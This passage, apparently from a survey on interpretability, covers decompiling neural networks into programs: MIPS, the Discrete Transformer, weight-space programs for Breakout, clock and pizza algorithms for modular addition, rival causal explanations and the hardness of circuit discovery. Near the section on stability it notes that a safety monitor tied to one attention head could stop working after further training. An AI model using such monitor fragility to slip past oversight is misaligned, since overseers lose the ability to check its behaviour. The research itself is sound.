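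For the addition of two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS read as two bits. One was the output and the other was the carry. If s and t are the next two digits and c is the old carry, the extracted program computes

output = s XOR t XOR c

new carry = 1 if s + t + c > 1, otherwise 0

This is the method children learn for decimal addition. When both digits are 1 and there is no incoming carry, the program writes 0 and carries 1.

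MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples alone, solved 30. Michaud and colleagues had excluded every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so whenever MIPS failed, the network had learned the task but MIPS couldn't extract a program from it. Sometimes this was because noise blurred the clusters, and sometimes because the network stored information as a continuous quantity.

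A program verifier proved that the extracted addition program works for binary numbers of any length. Proving this from the network's weights alone would be much harder. The proof covers the program, so it applies to the network only to the extent that the network behaves the same way.

*Weights to Code* extends this approach to the Discrete Transformer, a transformer designed for extraction. Each value gets its own place in the residual stream, so features can't overlap. Each attention head copies one value from one position, and each small MLP usually reads only two values. These choices start as soft mixtures, and gradually lowering a temperature during training forces each one towards a single option.

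For each attention head, extraction then tests whether the head always attends a fixed number of steps back, or always picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each MLP, it searches for a formula that fits the recorded inputs and outputs. It assembles the program by working backwards from the answer and leaving out variables with very small weights.

One task is to output 1 when exactly one of the last two bits is 1. After simplification, the extracted formula was

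y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

The two-input network that opens the comparison between code and weights computes the same function for bits but never multiplies its inputs. A formula that fits an MLP's inputs and outputs describes only what the MLP returns, not how its neurons compute it. The same is true of the formulas that MIPS fits to its tables.

The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, and MIPS had solved 21 of the same 24. The worst results were 67% accuracy on dividing a binary number by three and 2% on simulating motion in a magnetic field. Unlike MIPS, the Discrete Transformer could also handle five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object. The tasks were favourable, because the researchers left out rules that their formula search couldn't express, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome.

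A network's architecture also affects which algorithm it learns. Without MLPs, the Discrete Transformer learned to find the larger of two numbers by attention instead of arithmetic. An extracted program therefore describes the network trained for extraction, and an ordinary transformer may solve the same task differently.

### Programs written into weights and read back

The Breakout network that two AI agents translated into Python is an extreme case of a network with a simple program inside. Researchers at MIT had reported that GPT-6 Astra could write such networks in a single reply, without tools. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026) repeated the experiment three times, and Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307.

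Astra was not just recalling a Breakout network from its training data. The researchers made a version of the game with left and right swapped and another with the board upside down. A network written for the standard game scored almost nothing on these versions, but the networks Astra wrote for them averaged 515.

The network the agents decompiled uses only six of its 32 first-layer units. Two units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks. Both agents found this plan in the weights, and it matched the design Astra had described when writing the network.

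There is strong evidence that the agents were reading the weights. An agent that knows Breakout could write a good program for it without understanding the network, but these agents also translated networks that played badly, with scores of 14 and 1, and their programs reproduced the mistakes in every game state tested. The agents could also reproduce the outputs of Astra's network without being told what the game was.

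Trained networks look very different:

| | Breakout network written by Astra | Network trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 815 of 20,486 | Nearly all |
| Median size of those weights | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | Below 9 |

A program can represent the on/off units in Astra's network exactly with `if` statements. In a trained network, many small weights contribute to each result, and a reader has to decide which ones matter.

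The researchers also trained networks on three new games and asked Astra to describe each game from the weights. Astra reliably recovered the layout but mostly missed the rules. For Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but described the player as catching a mole by stepping on it, when the player had to choose the "do nothing" action. A simple heatmap of the first layer also shows much of the layout, because weights from squares that were never active during training keep their small starting values. Astra's success at recovering the layout is therefore not evidence that it could decompile these networks.

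Some tasks may not have a convenient program to recover. The networks Astra wrote to classify handwritten digits had an average accuracy of 49.6%. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82.0%, and a trained network of the same size reached 96.7%. Results from Breakout may therefore not generalise to other tasks, because a few rules about the ball are enough to play it well.

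### What a successful rebuild proves

If a copy behaves like the original, the description, along with any help the builder had, was enough to reproduce that behaviour on the inputs tested. The description may still be useless to a person. The unpruned D-RASP program, for example, would pass the test perfectly if the layer-norm assumption held, but nobody could read its 16 million lines.

Matching behaviour also does not show that the original works the same way inside. How well it supports that conclusion depends on how the researchers obtained the description. Huang and colleagues translate the network's own weights into a program and test what they can remove, so the remaining lines correspond to real paths through the network. This is better evidence than a match from a program guessed from examples. The correspondence is weaker where the method trains new constants or refits an MLP,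 and the 90% threshold allows the program to disagree with the model on up to one input in ten. Astra's design notes provided an independent check for the Breakout network, but few trained networks have such notes.

Extracted programs also lack a check like module F1, which compares the copy's structure with the original's. Researchers could create such a check by decompiling the InterpBench networks and comparing each recovered program step by step with the planted program. This suggestion is an inference from the two lines of work.

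A failed rebuild is even harder to interpret. The description may be incomplete, but the builder may also be too weak or have too little time, as the coding agent perhaps did. If the system is a neural network, there may also be no short program to find.

All the networks rebuilt so far are tiny. The Breakout network has 20,486 weights, and the recurrent networks in MIPS had hidden states of 1 to 81 numbers. The largest transformer that Huang and colleagues decompiled had four layers, 16 heads and a residual stream of 256 numbers. If its MLPs have the usual width, its layers contain roughly 3 million weights. The counting method that gave 16 million lines for four layers would give about 6 × 10³² lines for the unpruned program for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers.

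Each of these rebuilt networks also performs only one task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a simple RASP program, because it has to learn grammar, facts and many skills. They think language models more plausibly contain short programs for particular jobs, since researchers have found induction heads in them. Nobody has yet used this method to extract such a program from a language model.

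## Limits: rival descriptions, instability and computational cost

Better tools and larger budgets might overcome some of these failures to rebuild a network, but they won't show which description is right when several fit equally well. A description that fits the current version of a network may also fail on the next one, and some descriptions take too much computation to find.

### Several views of one program

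Software engineers are used to describing one system in more than one way. Philippe Kruchten's *The 4+1 View Model of Architecture* (1995) describes a system through four main views: what it does for its users, what runs at the same time, how developers organise the code, and which machine runs which part. A few example uses connect the four. The phone version of the household program has three layers in one view and two machines in another, and these descriptions don't contradict each other.

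Rival descriptions exist within a single view too. The developers of the camera program separated its "source" and "sink" sides, while SARIF grouped the data-processing files that both sides share. The developers' grouping would suit someone who has to change the sink, and SARIF's would suit someone looking for duplicated code. Engineers can usually choose by purpose without asking which grouping is real, but interpretability researchers tend to ask because they hope to find the algorithm that the network actually runs.

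### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is ordinary addition followed by taking a remainder, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda's group found that a small transformer trained on this task uses a "clock" algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later described a second algorithm in very similar networks.

Both algorithms place each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa). The step w is 2πk/p, where p is the number at which sums wrap around and k is a whole number determined during training. With p = 12 and k = 1, each step is 30°.

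The clock adds angles. The numbers 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°, which add up to 390°, or 30°, the position of 1. To add angles using coordinates, the network has to multiply the coordinates, because cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb. Attention can do this multiplication.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15°, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 lies at 195°, on the opposite side of the centre. Both are on one line through the centre, as is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1. The network only has to compute which line the midpoint is on. It can do that with absolute values, which are easy to build from units of the form max(0, x).

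The two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which makes some sums harder than others:

| Sum | Right answer | Clock's score for it | Pizza's score for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

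The last two sums both have their midpoint at the centre, so one circle isn't enough to distinguish them. Networks get around this by using several circles with different values of k.

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one forced to attend equally to every position. Both learned the task, but the score for the right answer depended strongly on a − b only in the equal-attention network. When they isolated single circles in that network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. They then trained networks that blended the two kinds of attention in different proportions. Those with little ordinary attention mostly learned the pizza and those with a lot mostly learned the clock, and wider networks switched at a higher proportion of ordinary attention. Only 34% of the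 one-layer networks that mastered the task arranged the numbers in circles, so neither formula describes what the majority did.

Two later papers deny that the clock and the pizza are separate algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine its remainder after division by 12. In the networks, each group of neurons with the same k narrows down the answer, and the groups together identify it.

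Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, looked at the first layer of neurons after attention. Before the nonlinear step, each neuron computes roughly

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal, the activations of a group of neurons form a filled disc, as in the pizza. If they are independent, the activations form a torus, the surface of a ring. Under the assumptions of their theorem, the clock's pattern can't occur in this layer. They trained hundreds of networks, and the shifts were nearly always close to equal, with ordinary attention as well as equal attention. Even the "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published formed a disc.

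This is strong evidence about the first layer, but the networks still behave differently. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a circle, the equal-attention network failed completely at particular values of a − b, while the ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. Researchers need that distinction to predict the errors of a damaged network, but they can reasonably treat the two as versions of one algorithm when asking whether networks tend to learn similar solutions.

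### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

A single network can have rival explanations too. In the small two-input network, one description is that h₁ counts the inputs that are on. Another is that h₁ indicates whether at least one input is on, h₂ indicates whether both are, and the output means "at least one but not both". If any output above 0.5 counts as a 1, both descriptions correctly predict the result of every interchange intervention on h₁ and h₂.

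These two descriptions are closely related. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for conflicting descriptions. They trained a network on the same task, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, so that it was small enough for a computer to check every circuit. They then searched in two directions.

They first ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each circuit, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates so that every gate followed from the ones before it. This produced an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. They then started with two candidate algorithms instead and looked for groups of neurons that passed every interchange test. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

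As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first match.

The 45,000 readings aren't very surprising, because they only had to fit the activations in circuits that gave the right outputs. The 159 matches are more worrying, since each had passed a causal test. Both counts depend on a simplified setup in which every variable is a 0 or a 1. Networks trained on up to four logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, so a network that performs more tasks may have fewer rival explanations for each. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

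### Mappings that fit anything

Causal abstraction requires a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
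- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that an activation identifies its input. A powerful enough mapping can therefore look up the input, compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, and store it in a separate coordinate. After a researcher swaps that coordinate, the mapping only has to return some activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The mapping alone can produce the match with the algorithm, so the test provides no information about how the network computes.

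Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They tested Pythia language models against an algorithm for indirect object identification whose one internal variable is the order in which the two names appear. With a flexible mapping, models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy, although they couldn't do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

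One way to check a mapping is to test it on sentences with names that weren't in its training data. In the same experiments, accuracy on such sentences was low, so the mapping had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of finding a variable that the model used.

### Choosing between rival descriptions

One reply is to allow only simple mappings, usually linear ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) sets out the case for this restriction, which is that if a linear function can extract a piece of information, later parts of the system can probably read it easily. The paper also mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, though it reports no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable like that. As one would hope, the accuracy of linear mappings in the experiments by Sutter and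 colleagues roughly followed the model's own accuracy as it learned the task.

However, linear mappings can also find variables that the model doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Suppose one activation, n, controls the verb, and the model writes "are" if n is positive and "is" otherwise. For a singular subject, n is −0.5. Another activation, g, is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", but no later part of the model uses it.

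A researcher now tests the diagonal direction n + g. Its value is −1.5 for "the man" and 0.5 for "the woman". Copying the value for "the woman" into the run on "the man" raises n + g by 2, adding 1 to both n and g, so n becomes 0.5 and the model writes "are". Gender then appears to control the verb, although the model never connects the two. These numbers are invented, but the researchers found such "parasite features" in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. Testing on unseen words probably wouldn't expose the mistake, because g would separate new masculine and feminine nouns just as well.

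Another option is to prefer the shortest description. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* adapts the principle of minimum description length, which scores an explanation by its length plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the network's behaviour from it. The researcher sets a minimum level of faithfulness, then looks for the simplest explanation that reaches it. An explanation's complexity includes its parts, the connections between them, and the work of relating the parts to concepts people understand.

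This should help with the most extreme cases. An eight-layer nonlinear mapping takes far more space to describe than an algorithm with one variable, so an explanation that needs such a mapping would lose badly if the mapping counted toward its length. The approach helps less with close rivals. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, and in their experiments simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one. Length also depends on the language of the description. The clock algorithm is shorter in a language with built-in multiplication, and the pizza algorithm is shorter in one with built-in absolute values. The case for this approach is so far theoretical, and a similar tie-breaker failed in software recovery, where the household program's grouping with the highest TurboMQ wasn't the engineer's design.

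Researchers could also accept several explanations, as software engineers do. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but predict the same results. If the aim is prediction or control, any explanation that achieves it may be good enough. But software views are compatible because they answer different questions about one program. Two circuits that are each proposed as the sole mechanism for the same behaviour imply different results for some edit, and a researcher who plans to make that edit can't accept both.

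### Does the description survive the next version?

Maintainers want a recovered architecture to change only a little when the code changes a little. In *Comparison of Clustering Algorithms in the Context of Software Evolution* (2005), Jingwei Wu, Ahmed Hassan and Richard Holt tested six algorithms for this stability on successive versions of five large open-source systems. They also checked whether the groupings resembled an authoritative structure and avoided both huge and tiny clusters. The most stable algorithm's groupings had little resemblance to the authoritative structure, while the least stable algorithm had the best spread of cluster sizes. They concluded that the algorithms needed significant improvement before they could support large projects over time.

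Stability by itself is therefore worth little, because a program that always puts every file in one cluster is perfectly stable, and so is a circuit method that always returns the whole network.

Circuits seem to be more stable when researchers describe them in general terms. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed the indirect object circuit through training and across model sizes. The overall algorithm stayed the same even when different components carried it out. Larger models used more components, and the set of components in their circuits was steadier, although it could still change a lot late in training. This resembles a program that keeps its three-layer structure while developers move functions from file to file, though the comparison is an inference. A safety monitor attached to one attention head could therefore stop working after further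 training, even if the model still used the same algorithm.

Makou and colleagues found that their circuits for rare and common words differed without computing different things. The connections shared by most word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy the answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one, depending on a cue. In six of these models, separate ablations had confirmed that copying and recall used different components, and the tests correctly found two mechanisms. Makou and colleagues suggest extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that most runs select. Comparing the sizes of circuits may also be more reliable than comparing which parts they contain. When Sheng and Fu repeated their extractions,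 the order of their training conditions by circuit size stayed the same.

Evidence is mixed on whether networks trained from different random starting weights learn the same algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained modular addition networks from 100 starting points per design and found nearly the same sequence of shapes with ordinary and equal attention. The decompiled networks that find the most frequent symbol also gave the same program from all ten starting points. But Zhong and colleagues report that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights can change the algorithm it learns. A researcher who has explained one network should at least check a few others trained on the same task before claiming to explain how networks do it.

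### What the hardness results rule out

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is the best-known limit on analysing programs. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever reports a negative food total. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can give the right answer for every program.

The theorem still allows an engineer to prove the property for one particular program, or to use a tool that sometimes returns "don't know". It also doesn't cover the structure of the code, so a tool can always determine whether `totals` contains a call to `rules`. It doesn't cover architecture either, because two programs that compute exactly the same thing can have different architectures.

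The theorem doesn't apply to a transformer with a fixed maximum input length either. Such a model has a finite number of possible inputs and always finishes running, so in principle someone could try them all. But GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the number of possible full-length inputs has more than 4,800 digits.

The practical obstacle is therefore time. Steven Woods and Qiang Yang proved in *The Program Understanding Problem* (1996) that program understanding, as they defined it, is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case of it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other notoriously difficult problems. Given a library of plans, which are templates for standard pieces of code such as "read each record, test it and add it to a total", the task is to find these plans in a program, where their parts may be scattered among unrelated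 lines. A plan with five parts could match a program of 1,000 lines in roughly 10¹⁵ ways. Even a much simpler version of the task is NP-hard.

Finding the best grouping is also hard. *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation* (2000), by Jianbo Shi and Jitendra Malik, includes a proof that finding the smallest normalised cut is NP-complete. For a fixed number of clusters, minimising the normalised cut is equivalent to maximising TurboMQ, so the result also applies to Bunch's problem when links can have different weights.

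Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied the equivalent questions for neural networks in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024). They defined many tasks that a researcher might set, such as finding the smallest circuit that preserves a network's output, and analysed them for simple networks made only of MLP layers. Many of the tasks are intractable. Limiting features of the network or the circuit often doesn't help, and neither does settling for an approximate answer. Even a small circuit can be hard to find because there are so many candidates. For example, GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which can form more than 700 trillion different sets of ten.

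Some less ambitious goals are easy to meet, such as finding a circuit that works and contains at least one unit it can't do without. A researcher can start with the whole network and remove units one by one until the behaviour breaks. The circuit just before the break meets the goal, though it may be far from the smallest.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and real systems are often much easier. In Woods and Yang's problem, the constraints between the parts of a plan rule out most combinations early. If the constraints leave ten candidates for each of the five parts, only 100,000 combinations remain. Woods and Yang responded to their hardness result by proposing search methods that exploit such constraints. Bunch's hill climbing and the circuit method EAP don't guarantee the best answer, but they run on systems far too large for an exhaustive search.

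Missing the highest-scoring answer may also do little harm when, as with TurboMQ, that answer isn't necessarily the right one. Mathematical hardness matters much more when someone needs a guarantee, because a proof that a model has no harmful mechanism has to cover every case, including the worst.

### Must an undesigned system have a clean design?

All this assumes that there is a tidy description to find, but some evidence suggests that trained networks are messy.

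In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for several circuits that do the same job, penalising each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. For indirect object identification, they found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each scored the right name higher every time with all other connections set to zero, yet they shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Another circuit had three connections, none of them essential, because the search could find a good circuit without any one of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that models spread a task over many partly redundant mechanisms.

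One of their own results complicates this conclusion. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, along with the rest of the model. But what remained ranked the right name higher only 46.2% of the time, which is about chance. If the second circuit normally did the job independently, it should have kept working. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are crucial, or other parts of the model interfere. The search may also have built circuits that work in isolation but the intact model doesn't rely on.

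The equal-attention network for modular addition got only 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, so it was combining several imperfect copies of the same algorithm. It also had three further circles that contributed little to its answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these formed early in training to cover the weaknesses of the main circles and then lost most of their influence. They resemble dead code, which stays in a program after it has stopped being useful.

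Eroded software is a good comparison for neural networks because it works without having a clean design. By 2004, a neat diagram of Ant's three original layers would have been inaccurate. Programs erode partly because users reward working features and rarely see the structure. Training likewise rewards correct outputs much more directly than tidy internals. Unlike Ant, though, a network has no earlier design to compare it with.

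*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* offers a theoretical reason for optimism by citing a result that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be broken into a manageable number of simple parts, each with only a few inputs. But this result is about functions, not the networks that learn them. An eroded household program can produce the same totals as a tidy one, and knowing that a tidy version exists doesn't make the eroded one easier to follow. The paper also discusses the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system, though its formal results don't depend on that conjecture.

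Engineers can restructure an eroded program until it fits a clean design again, but the nearest equivalent for a neural network, sparse training, produces a different network.
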